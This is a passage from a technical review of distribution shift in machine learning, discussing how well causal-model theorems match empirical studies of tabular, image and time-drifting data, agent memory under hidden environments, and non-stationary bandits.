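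Models with better graphs therefore tended to predict better, but this correlation disappeared among models trained at the same q. Networks that could observe the full state were equally accurate with or without a graph. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the interventions, not the quality of the graph, produced the robustness.

One reason may be that, under full observation, a new policy only causes a covariate shift. It changes how often each combination of state and actions occurs, but not the distribution of the next state given that combination. A network that has learned this distribution needs no separate graph. Random actions also expose the network to combinations that experts would avoid. This wider coverage may not be the whole explanation, because in a further test on tic-tac-toe, data from interventions led to better predictions than the same share of data chosen only for coverage.

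The graph did help when the networks received only part of the state or when the layout of the environment changed. Under partial observation, unobserved parts of the state can act like the students' motivation, so the relation between the network's input and what happens next may depend on the agents' policy. Networks given a deliberately corrupted graph did worse than networks given no graph.

These findings are compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which does not require an agent to have an explicit graph. But they do not confirm it, because Ghosh and colleagues measured the accuracy of the graph estimated from the recordings and did not extract a causal model from the networks that had no graph.

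Ghosh and colleagues also derive a bound on the error under a new policy that is proportional to 1/√(Nqⁿ), where N is the number of recordings and n is the number of agents. With three agents, halving q would require eight times as many recordings to keep the same bound. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and they treat the bound as only a qualitative guide elsewhere. The bound also doesn't predict that very high values of q can worsen performance, as they did in some of the altered environments. Because random actions can be dangerous in a real robot, they advise against using them uniformly outside simulation without a separate safety layer.

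## What shifts in real datasets look like

Outside a simulation, researchers seldom know which mechanism has changed. They usually have records from two places or periods. From these they can measure how much worse a model does on the second set and which distributions differ. Most of this work uses tables listing features such as age or occupation for each person.

### How often P(Y|X) changes

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used five datasets from US census surveys and traffic records. They trained 22 types of model on data from one place, such as California, and tested them on data from others. In 169 comparisons, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. A change in P(Y|X) accounted for more than half of the fall in 87.2% of these comparisons, and more than 60% of the fall in 70.2% of them.

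To divide up each fall, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). If the old inputs have density p(x) and the new ones q(x), the method constructs an intermediate population with density proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which consists mainly of inputs that are common in both places. It then changes one thing at a time. First it moves from the old inputs to the intermediate population, then it replaces the old P(Y|X) with the new one, and finally it moves to the new inputs. The middle step gives the part of the fall due to P(Y|X).

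| Data and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to outcomes given inputs | R² between old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxis, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
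| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially, by drawing 80% of the training data from people aged 25 or under and reversing the proportions in the test data. They did this because changes in P(X) were prominent in only one of the natural shifts, the one from 2010 to 2017. The last column shows how well a model's accuracy on the old data predicts its accuracy on the new data. The prediction is good when the shift is mainly in P(X) and poor otherwise, so the most accurate model on the old data may not be the most accurate on the new data.

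These percentages describe only shifts that did a lot of damage. Liu and colleagues also looked at five popular benchmarks where a model is trained on the largest demographic group and tested on the smallest. They measured relative regret, which is the model's error on the smallest group divided by the error of the best model for that group, minus 1. It was small in all five, so one model was close to the best for both groups.

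*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expanded the study, and its August 2025 revision covers eight datasets, 172 comparisons and 45 methods. Changes in P(Y|X) are still the most common kind of shift. Methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones, and details such as the underlying model type mattered more than the set of shifts a method was meant to guard against.

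### Changes in the outcome rate

We cannot tell from a change in P(Y|X) which mechanism changed. Suppose a test is positive for 60% of the sick and 5% of the healthy, and the disease rate rises from 20% to 50%. A doctor who treats only patients who test positive is wrong about 12.0% of patients before the change and 22.5% after it. In the method above, the error rises from 12.0% to 13.0% in the first step and to 24.7% in the second, then falls to 22.5% in the third. The method attributes the second step to P(Y|X), and that step is larger than the whole increase. Yet this is a pure label shift, which Richens and Everitt's class includes as a mixture of local interventions. The doctor's regret is still zero, because treating only the positives remains the best policy.

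This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues appear to disagree with *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), which tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Accuracy fell by between 1.25 points, for predicting incomes in a new US region, and 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly. Larger falls tended to go with larger changes in P(Y) (a correlation of about 0.7), but had no clear relation to the measured changes in P(X) or P(Y|X). A change in P(Y) usually changes P(Y|X) too, so the two studies may partly be describing the same changes in different terms.

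The evidence for P(Y) is also limited. A regression on a model's original accuracy and the change in P(Y) explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy after the shift, but it covered only 15 tasks, four of which had much larger changes in P(Y) than the rest. And a change in P(Y) can have many causes, including a change in the inputs.

Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data rose together, whereas Liu and colleagues often found a weak relation. The comparisons differ because Gardner and colleagues pooled all their tasks, and some tasks are easier than others in both settings. No method consistently beat standard models built from decision trees. Some methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap between the two accuracies, but mainly by doing worse on the original data. Both benchmarks mostly compare groups or places. *Understanding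 the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) follows later work that splits the data by time instead.

### Causal features against all features

If the direct causes of an outcome determine it in the same way everywhere, a model that uses only those causes should predict well in new domains. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks, most of them from TableShift. They used earlier research to sort each task's features into groups. In the diabetes task, for example, they classified four of the 25 features as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. They classified obesity and diet as "arguably causal" because diabetes may also affect them, and high blood pressure and heart disease as "anti-causal" because diabetes raises the risk of both.

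They trained about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new setting, within the margin of error. Models that used only causal features did not even have a smaller fall in accuracy between the two settings. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new setting in all five tasks that had them. Algorithms that try to discover the causes from the data seldom returned any. Invariant causal prediction, the method that Peters and colleagues applied to yeast genes, returned causes in one of six tasks.

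The causal models had very few features, only 5 in two intensive-care tasks where the full models had 7,491. In seven tasks they essentially predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Models using the larger "arguably causal" feature sets did better, and in 15 tasks their drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from the full models'. The study is therefore strong evidence against discarding every feature whose causal role is uncertain, but weaker evidence about models that have all the real causes.

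Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory. The guarantee for causal features requires that the data include every direct cause of the outcome and that the shift act only on the features. It also concerns the worst case over arbitrarily large shifts. In their simulations, causal features were the best choice only when the shift was strong. They doubt that real tabular datasets meet these conditions, and mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

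They suggest one reason why using all the features works. If each setting is a reweighted version of the others, with every weight positive, the best predictor in one should be the best in all. This is true under covariate shift, where the weights depend only on the inputs. It can fail when the weights depend on the outcome, as when the disease rate in the original clinic fell to 5% and the doctor had to stop treating positives.

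Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* by re-examining three of the tasks where causal features had done worst. Many of the features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome had changed most, while many of the other features had a stable relation to it. They conclude that either the labels were wrong or hidden variables had interfered.

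There is also a simpler possibility. The theory predicts that the outcome's distribution stays fixed given all its direct causes together, but the outcome's relation to any single cause can change when the other causes become more or less common, even if no variables are hidden.

Machlanski and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with simulated data in which

y = ax + s b·r + noise

Here x is a causal feature and r is a set of non-causal ones. The equation describes a statistical relation, because an r that caused y would be a causal feature too. In the training data, s = 1. A model with all the features does better if s is still 1 in the test data, and a model with only x does better if s changes to −1. If r is a single feature independent of x, and the coefficients and variances all equal 1, the expected squared error is 1 + (1 − s)² for the full model and 1 + s² for the causal one. The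 causal model does better only if s falls below one half. A moderate weakening of the non-causal relation would therefore not justify discarding r.

### Shifts in hidden common causes

Suppose we use a person's education to predict whether they have a high income, but don't observe the local economy, which affects both. In strong local economies, 40% of people are graduates, and high incomes go to 70% of graduates and 30% of others. In weak ones, 20% are graduates, and high incomes go to 40% of graduates and 10% of others. In the training data, 90% of people live in strong economies, compared with only 10% in the new data.

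| | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| People in strong economies | 90% | 10% |
| Graduates | 38% | 22% |
| People with high incomes | 43% | 19% |
| High incomes among graduates | 68% | 45% |
| High incomes among others | 27% | 12% |
| Graduates among people with high incomes | 60% | 53% |

Only one mechanism has changed, but P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) all differ. This is neither a covariate shift nor a label shift. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, express the reason in a formula. If U is the hidden variable, then

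P(y|x) = the sum over u of P(y|x, u) P(u|x)

The first factor on the right stays fixed, but the second changes with the population. In this example, the best prediction for graduates changes from high income to low. Someone who kept the old rule would still see accuracy rise from 71% to 79%, with a regret of only 0.02.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that such hidden changes explain Nastl and Hardt's results. If the relation between inputs and outcome differs from place to place, a single invariant rule is not enough, and a model must learn relationships specific to each environment. Non-causal features can help because they carry information about the hidden variable. In the example, local house prices might reveal the state of the economy without affecting anyone's income.

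Their theorem uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Ŷ be the prediction, φ the representation of the inputs that the model uses, and E the environment. Applying the standard chain rule for mutual information in two ways and averaging the results gives

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y|E) − ½ I(φ;E|Y) + ½ I(Y;E) + ½ I(φ;E) − ½ I(Y;E|φ) − I(φ;Y|Ŷ)

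The first term is the information that the representation carries about the outcome within each environment. The last is the information in the representation that the prediction does not use. The middle four terms measure how distributions differ between environments. These four cancel when a hidden variable affects both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X, according to the theorem. A model should then maximise the first term minus the last, so Reddy and colleagues recommend learning what holds within each environment.

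The proof needs a stronger assumption than the theorem mentions. For the case where X causes Y, it uses two inequalities:

I(φ;E|Y) ≥ I(φ;E) and I(Y;E) ≥ I(Y;E|φ)

By the chain rule, I(φ;E|Y) − I(φ;E) and I(Y;E|φ) − I(Y;E) are the same number. The first inequality requires this number to be at least zero and the second requires it to be at most zero, so both hold only if it is zero. The case where Y causes X has the same problem. In effect, the theorem assumes that the representation is equally informative about the outcome whether or not one takes the environment into account. Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues keep both inequalities in *When Shifts Happen*, the slides for the 2026 conference version.

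A small example violates this assumption. Two hospitals are the same size, but only one gives its patients a certain drug, which the records omit. The drug changes how often a blood reading is high and reverses the effect of a high reading. In the hospital that uses the drug, 60% of patients have high readings, and exactly those patients deteriorate. In the other, 40% have high readings, and exactly those with low readings deteriorate. Across both hospitals, 60% of patients with high readings deteriorate, and so do 60% of those with low readings. The reading alone therefore carries no information about the outcome, but the theorem's formula gives 0.97 bits for a model that uses only the reading.

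Still, the example supports the practical advice, because a person can predict perfectly if they know the hospital but cannot use the reading at all if they don't.

Reddy and colleagues also show by simulation that a model can sometimes recover the missing information from the inputs. A simplified version has Y = X − 2U, where U is the same for everyone in an environment and X equals U plus individual variation with mean zero. Within each environment, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1. But environments with a higher U have higher values of X and lower values of Y, so a regression on all the data together can slope downwards. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. The average of X in each environment equals U, so the rule

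prediction = X − 2 × (average X in this environment)

is correct everywhere. In their simulation, giving a linear model summary statistics of X for each environment recovered the true relationship, and adding a feature that depended on U improved its predictions further. The model still applies one formula in every environment, and the formula works because P(Y|X, U) never changes.

The evidence from real data is less clear. Reddy and colleagues estimated the changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) on eight TableShift datasets, found all of them significantly above zero, and took this as evidence of hidden common causes. But their estimates for P(Y|X) are close to 2 in seven of the eight datasets. These must be wrong, because the quantity being estimated, I(Y;E|X), cannot exceed 1 bit when the outcome is yes or no. Even correct estimates would not show that hidden common causes exist, because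 changes in observed variables can also alter all four distributions. Reddy and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest hidden variables for each dataset. Its suggestions, such as state welfare policies, are plausible but are not measurements.

They also compared Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. The table shows average accuracy in the new setting over the datasets.

| Model | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
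|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's loss) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from adding features that may be causes. Adding the remaining features helped XGBoost slightly and made the other two models slightly worse. These averages therefore give little support to the idea that clearly non-causal features make the full models robust. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (2026), a follow-up by the same group (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues), examines why boosted trees such as XGBoost handle these shifts better than methods designed for generalisation.

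Language models face a similar difficulty. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) divides shifts into observable and unobservable parts and finds that established methods address only the observable part.

### Whether a hidden shift is an intervention

If we draw only education and income, the shift in the example seems to change everything at once. Once we add the local economy, U, to the graph, the shift is a mixture of local interventions, with do(U=weak) applied with probability 8/9 and no change otherwise. Richens and Everitt require the graph to contain every common cause, observed or not, so their class of shifts includes this one. Frequent changes in P(Y|X) in real data are therefore not evidence that real shifts fall outside the class.

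This argument can be taken too far. We could add a "place" variable and draw arrows from it to everything else, and then any difference between California and Puerto Rico would be a hard intervention on one variable. But the mechanisms would have to specify what happens in each place, and an agent trained only in California would have no data about the mechanisms for Puerto Rico. Adding a variable makes the theorem informative only if the agent could have learned that variable's effects, for instance because the training data include both strong and weak economies.

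The agent also needs to know about the shift. An agent told that most people in the new region live in weak economies can work out the new predictions if it knows enough about the economy's effects. The models in these studies received no such description. For shifts in hidden variables, the missing information, rather than the form of the change, is often what keeps the theorem from applying.

### Intensive care and replication studies

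Data from many sites can show which changes are typical and help prepare a model for a new site. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Malte Londschien and colleagues (2025) combined nine databases with about 400,000 intensive-care patients. Anchor regression and a version of it built from decision trees both improved predictions at hospitals left out of training, especially those least like the rest. This result is more encouraging for causally inspired methods than Nastl and Hardt's, perhaps because anchor regression keeps all the features and only limits how much the model relies on unstable relations.

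The study also measured how useful outside data are to a hospital. A hospital with almost no data of its own should use the outside model unchanged, one with a moderate amount should refit that model, and one with plenty gains nothing from the outside data. In the last case, the model's knowledge comes from the hospital's new data, not the original training.

*Beyond Reweighting*, by Ying Jin, Naoki Egami and Dominik Rothenhäusler, analyses 680 replication studies from 65 sites. Adjusting for measured differences between participants did not fully explain why the results differed, so P(Y|X) had changed too. After suitable standardisation, however, the size of the change in P(X) was often an upper limit on the change in P(Y|X). This fits Jeong and Rothenhäusler's model of many small random changes.

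### Synthetic and natural changes to images

Liu and colleagues expect P(Y|X) to be more stable for images than for tables, because an image usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. People in any country would label a photograph of a dog as a dog, but the income of people with the same degree can vary from place to place.

Researchers often test image models with synthetic changes, such as added noise or blur. Adding noise is a mixture of translations, so it is close to the theorem's local interventions. Blurring changes each pixel based on its neighbours, so it counts as local only if we treat the whole image as one variable. Natural shifts come from taking new photographs, for instance of household objects in unusual positions.

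Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Models with higher ordinary accuracy also tend to do better after a shift, so the researchers tested whether each model did better than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Robustness to synthetic changes brought little or no such advantage on natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception to the generally poor results, and it helped in several cases but left most of the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy after a shift.

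We should expect this if a model can learn to ignore one particular disturbance. The correct label of a dog stays the same when the picture becomes noisy, so the model does not need to change its decision or know how dogs, backgrounds and cameras are related. The theorem requires the model to respond well to interventions on all of those variables, and adding noise tests only one.

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on images and captions from the internet, was much more robust to natural shifts than earlier models. Alex Fang and colleagues varied the training data and method separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022). They found that the diversity of the training images explained most of the gain and that learning from captions contributed little.

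Diverse training data might help a model generalise, or it might already contain the test conditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP models on web photographs after removing drawings, paintings and other renditions. These models did much worse on renditions than models trained on mixed data, so a substantial part of CLIP's apparent robustness came from having seen similar images. Testing a model on such images is hardly a distribution shift, and success on them is poor evidence of a causal model.

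### Fixed predictors and agents that can adapt

Nearly all these studies test a fixed predictor, which applies the same rule before and after the shift, whereas a policy oracle has a separate policy for each shift. If a fixed predictor's regret is high in a new place, we learn that the place needs a different rule, but not whether the system could have found that rule if someone had described the change.

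The failures are therefore compatible with the theorem, under which a causal model is necessary for low regret but may not be sufficient without information about the shift. The theorem is also compatible with the success of models that use all the features. The doctor in Richens and Everitt's framework uses a test result, which is an effect of the disease, to make a decision. Knowing the causal structure helps the doctor decide how far to trust that result after a shift, and gives no reason to ignore it.

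A more relevant experiment would describe the new setting to a system that can use the description, such as a language model, and vary the setting in small steps. In the income example, we could tell the system what share of people live in strong local economies and ask it to predict whether a graduate has a high income. The best prediction changes when that share falls below 20%. If the system changed its prediction near that point without first receiving the new income figures, this would show that it had learned something about how the economy affects education and income. To find out whether it also had the causal graph, we would need to ask it about other interventions, such as a programme that sends randomly selected people to university.

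## Drift over time and shifts the agent is not told about

Richens and Everitt illustrate their theorem with a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor cannot experiment on the new ward, but knows about the treatment. Their argument for extending the theorem to unknown shifts assumes that some agent does well without being told what changed, but for many pairs of shifts no agent can do well under both without being told which one occurred.

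### The regret of not knowing

Suppose a patient tests positive, and the doctor doesn't know whether the test works or is stuck at positive. The doctor treats positive patients with probability t and leaves negative ones untreated. If the test works, 18% of patients are sick with a positive result and 8% are healthy with a positive result, so the regret is 0.10 × (1 − t). If the test is stuck, all patients test positive, but 20% are sick and 80% are healthy, so the regret is 0.60 × t. Never treating has a regret of 0.10 if the test works, and always treating has a regret of 0.60 if it is stuck. The best compromise is to treat one positive patient in seven, which has a regret of 0.086 in both cases, because any other value of t increases the regret in one of them.

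No doctor who sees a single patient can keep regret below 0.086 in both cases, so Theorem 2 applies to no such doctor if we require a tighter bound. Richens and Everitt also mention agents that infer the shift and then act on what they inferred. The theorem applies to these agents if the resulting policies have low regret, which is possible when a shift lasts and leaves evidence.

For example, suppose one test in a hundred is stuck from the start of the day. A working test gives a positive result 26% of the time, so after three positive results in a row the probability that the test is stuck is

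0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.26³) = 0.36

After a fourth positive result, the probability that the test is stuck is 0.69. The doctor should stop treating positive patients once this probability exceeds 0.39, because they are then more likely to be healthy than sick. A doctor with a stuck test would therefore treat three patients and stop at the fourth. The expected loss is 3 × 0.60 = 1.8 correct decisions, or 0.018 per patient over a day with 100 patients. A single negative result would prove that the test was not stuck.

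To make this inference, the doctor needs to know how often tests get stuck, which the theorem does not require. If only one in a thousand did, the doctor would be right to continue until the fifth positive result. A causal model gives the effects of each intervention but not how common each one is.

Some shifts remain ambiguous however long the doctor waits. For example, reversing a quarter of the test results produces the same share of positives as raising the disease rate to 35%. Treating patients who test positive has a regret of 0.10 if the results were reversed, and not treating them has a regret of 0.25 if the disease rate rose. The best compromise has a regret of 0.071 in both cases, and more test results cannot reduce it.

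### Planning with a belief about the shift

Ceriscioli and Mohan extend this kind of inference to agents that act step by step. They use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that sees only part of its environment's state. Their example is a delivery rover that has a model of city streets in mild weather and then has to work where friction or visibility differs.

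The rover keeps a belief b(s, σ), which is the probability that the environment is in state s and that the shift σ is in force. After taking an action a and observing o, it updates the belief in proportion to

P(o | s′) × the sum over s of b(s, σ) × P(s′ | s, a; σ)

where s′ is the new state. The last factor comes from the causal model under the shift σ. The rover has to track the state and the shift together because the same observation can be evidence about both. If its wheels slip, it may have hit a patch of ice, or all the roads here may be slippery.

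Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, when the rover plans a fixed number of steps ahead, the best achievable utility is a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief. In the doctor's problem, for example, if the test is stuck with probability s, treating a positive patient is worth 0.692 − 0.492s and not treating is worth 0.308 + 0.492s. The best achievable utility is the higher of these two lines, which cross at s = 0.39. Standard planning algorithms depend on this shape, so they still work when the shift is unknown. Because the function is convex, information about the shift never lowers expected utility if getting it sacrifices none, and a planner can calculate whether an action that would reveal the shift gains more utility than it loses.

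The rover starts with a complete causal model, a list of possible shifts and a probability for each, and the shift stays the same while the rover acts. Ceriscioli and Mohan report no experiments, and the calculation may still take a lot of computing when there are many possible shifts. They show how an agent that already has a causal model could deal with unknown shifts, but not whether an agent could do so without one.

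### What an agent must remember

Yamin and colleagues study what low regret requires of an agent's memory. In their setting, the environment is fixed but hidden, and the agent knows its goal and the current state. Everything else it knows comes from its memory, which can be any function of what it has observed and done. They consider two environments that share a "bottleneck", a state that every near-optimal agent is likely to reach. At this state, the good actions in one environment are bad in the other. Their separation theorem states that if the agent has low enough regret in both environments, the probability distribution of its memory at the bottleneck must differ between them.

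The proof starts from the cost of a wrong action. Suppose near-optimal agents reach the bottleneck with probability at least r, a wrong action there costs at least G, and discounting multiplies values at that time by d. An agent whose regret is at most ε can then choose wrongly at the bottleneck with probability at most

ε / (r × d × G)

If r = 1, d = 0.9, G = 1 and ε = 0.09, this is 0.1. The agent therefore takes one of the first environment's good actions at least 90% of the time in that environment and at most 10% of the time in the other. For a given goal, its actions depend only on its memory, so the probability of some set of memory contents must differ by at least 0.8 between the two environments.

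The agent's memory does not have to distinguish between environments where the same action is best. The doctor must remember whether the test seems stuck, but can forget whether the disease rate is 20% or 35%. A note reading "test broken" would be enough, so the theorem does not imply that the memory contains a causal model.

Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in ForkWorld, a simulated corridor that ends in a fork. The agent's goal is the end of the upper or lower arm, and in half of the episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped without notice. They trained six types of agent for 5,000 episodes each and repeated the training eight times. The recurrent agents carry an internal state from one step to the next. After training, Yamin and colleagues tried to predict each agent's environment and next state from its internal activity at the fork.

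| Agent | Success rate | Environment identified, first visit | Environment identified, later visits | Error in predicting the next state | Same error without using the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Window of three steps | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, sees states | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, sees states and actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
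| No memory, knows the environment | 1.00 | – | – | 0 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent, knows the environment | 0.78 | – | – | 0 | 0.52 |

The agent without memory did worse than the 50% it could have achieved by guessing, because contradictory training signals often left it wandering around the fork. The recurrent agents' failures probably come more from training than from missing information, since they succeeded at most 78% of the time even when they knew the environment. Higher success also did not mean a more recoverable model. Of the agents that had to infer the environment, the one with a three-step window succeeded most often, but its memory was less useful for predicting the next state than that of the first recurrent agent.

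The first-visit column shows a limit of the theorem. Regret in the theorem is relative to an agent that knows the environment from the start, and such an agent would pass through the fork once and never return. The first visit is therefore the only one that every near-optimal agent makes, and at that point no memory can contain the answer. So no agent in ForkWorld can meet the theorem's condition on regret, just as no doctor can have low regret in both cases with a first patient. A wrong first step loses only about 0.04, so an agent can try a direction and turn back with little loss, and the learned agents' memories do separate the environments afterwards. But the theorem covers only cases in which the evidence comes before the decision, as it would if the corridor had a bend that required an upward move.

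Yamin and colleagues' second theorem assumes that the memory is enough to predict how valuable each action would be for a rich set of artificial goals. One can then use the memory to calculate the approximate probability of each next state. This result follows largely from the assumption, because the artificial goals are constructed so that their values are averages over the next state.

Aran Nayebi, in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses a standard of regret that an agent can always meet in principle. The agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow a given series of actions, and its regret is relative to the best bet that anyone could make from the same history. It has no regret if the history contained no clue. Let p be the probability of the observation, m the distance between p and one half, and w the probability that the agent bets the wrong way. As a share of the best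 achievable chance of success, the regret is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If an observation has a probability of 0.8, an agent that bets the wrong way with probability w has a regret of 0.75w, so an agent with a regret of 0.03 bets the wrong way 4% of the time. Nayebi assumes only that this regret is low on average.

A theorem about memory follows. Suppose one doctor has seen a normal mixture of results and another has seen a long run of positives, and each now has a patient who tests positive. The probability of disease is about 0.692 for the first doctor's patient and 0.2 for the second's. If the doctors' memories did not distinguish these histories, both doctors would have to treat with the same probability, and their regret by this measure would average at least 0.278. An agent with low average regret must therefore have a memory that distinguishes such histories, provided the evaluation includes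 them often enough.

Nayebi applies this to hidden regimes, conditions that change which bet is best, and concludes that capable agents need persistent internal variables to track them. The paper compares these variables to emotions because they influence behaviour across many tasks, but it makes no claim about feelings. The comparison is loose, since the doctor's note about the broken test would also count as such a variable.

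An ordinary bet shows only whether the agent considers an observation more likely than not. To recover the probability, Nayebi lets the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with known odds, and varies the odds. This resembles the use of switching points in Richens and Everitt's proof. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. The method yields predictions about what would follow each series of actions, but these do not generally determine the causal graph. Nayebi notes that even complete knowledge of how an environment changes from one step to the next can leave the causal relations between simultaneous variables undetermined.

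### Drift as a sequence of interventions

Nayebi's theorem for fully observed environments assumes that the probabilities governing the environment never drift. But a changing regime can count as part of a hidden state if its changes follow a fixed rule. We can similarly think of drift as a sequence of interventions, one for each period. If the sequence has a pattern, the date partly describes the shift. For example, if the clinic's disease rate falls from 20% by one percentage point a month, a doctor who has noticed the trend knows to stop treating positives after ten months.

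In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to recognise such patterns. The original TabPFN learns from millions of synthetic tables, each generated by a random causal model. It then takes an entire new table as input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training. Its predictions approximate an average over the predictions of all the causal models that could have produced the table, weighted by each model's probability.

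Helli and colleagues let the causal models change over time. For each synthetic table, they choose a few arrows whose strengths will drift. A second random causal model takes the date as input and outputs the change in each strength. These changes are often correlated because they come from the same model. They are soft interventions but not local ones, because they alter how a variable responds to its causes. Theorem 3 covers them, but Theorems 1 and 2 do not use them.

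The network was trained on about 30 million synthetic tables and tested on later periods in 18 other datasets. Its test inputs included the date of each case but no description of what had changed. The table compares it with the strongest alternative on each measure. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Test data | Accuracy, best alternative | Accuracy, drift-resilient model | AUC, best alternative | AUC, drift-resilient model |
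|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 synthetic datasets | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| 10 real datasets | 0.712 | 0.736 | 0.820 | 0.822 |

The network learned to extrapolate the kind of drift it was trained on. In one synthetic example, given data from four periods, it correctly moved the boundary between two classes in later ones, while becoming less certain. On real data, the AUC improved by less than the margin of error, although the predicted probabilities became more reliable. Helli and colleagues attribute the difference partly to stronger shifts in their synthetic data and partly to the complexity of real shifts. They did not test whether the network identifies the causal model behind a table. Since it averages over many candidate models, it could predict well without identifying the right one.

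A later paper, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), reports less favourable results for the drift-resilient network on a varied set of covariate shifts. On every dataset where the shift harmed the ordinary TabPFN, it also harmed the drift-resilient version. The paper concludes that detecting a harmful shift is currently more reliable than adapting to it. This was a hard test for a network designed to follow trends over time, because a covariate shift need not follow any trend. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) instead adjusts how a model represents each feature according to the date, which could help if, for example, an income that was high in 1990 is ordinary today.

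### Measurements of decay

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured how models age on three datasets: school portraits from 1905 to 2013, product reviews from 2014 to 2023, and scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025. They trained each model on all the data up to a certain period and tested it on every period, earlier and later. The models that were most accurate in their own period tended to deteriorate fastest. Large pretrained networks, left unchanged except for a small added classifier, started with lower accuracy but lost it more gradually.

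Their explanation is that the most accurate models rely on details specific to a period. In the portraits, the task is to predict a person's sex, and hairstyles are a useful clue until fashions change. In causal terms, a change in fashion is a change in the mechanism that produces hairstyles. But a model whose accuracy decays slowly can still have high regret, because a model that starts with lower accuracy has less accuracy to lose. The pretrained networks may also have learned from material produced after the classifier's training period, in which case the later data were not entirely new to them.

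*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed fraud detectors through four successive periods. Their F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds detected, fell by 24–30%. The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes the same two quantities, fell by 45–49%. Retrained models had F1 scores 6.4–9.5% higher than a model that was never updated, but they also declined.

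The retrained models did better than the old one, so a better policy was available and the old model had some regret. The rest of the decline may have come from fraud becoming harder to detect, or from retraining that did not keep up. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) describes this ambiguity as a general problem, because the usual comparison of accuracy before and after a shift cannot separate harder data from a failure to adapt. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) makes a more informative comparison, between a model trained once, in January 2012, and one updated every month. The gap between them widens over time. Both models face the same data, so harder data alone probably doesn't explain the widening gap.

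### Relearning from feedback

Monthly updates are an alternative to knowing about shifts in advance. The simplest mathematical model of this is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among K options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, allow the average rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, to change at any time. They limit only the total variation V, which one finds by taking the largest change in any option's average reward at each step and adding these up. They compare the agent with one that always knows which option is currently best. Over T rounds, the lowest total regret that any agent can guarantee is of the order of

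(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

Here "of the order of" ignores constant factors and a factor that grows slowly with K.

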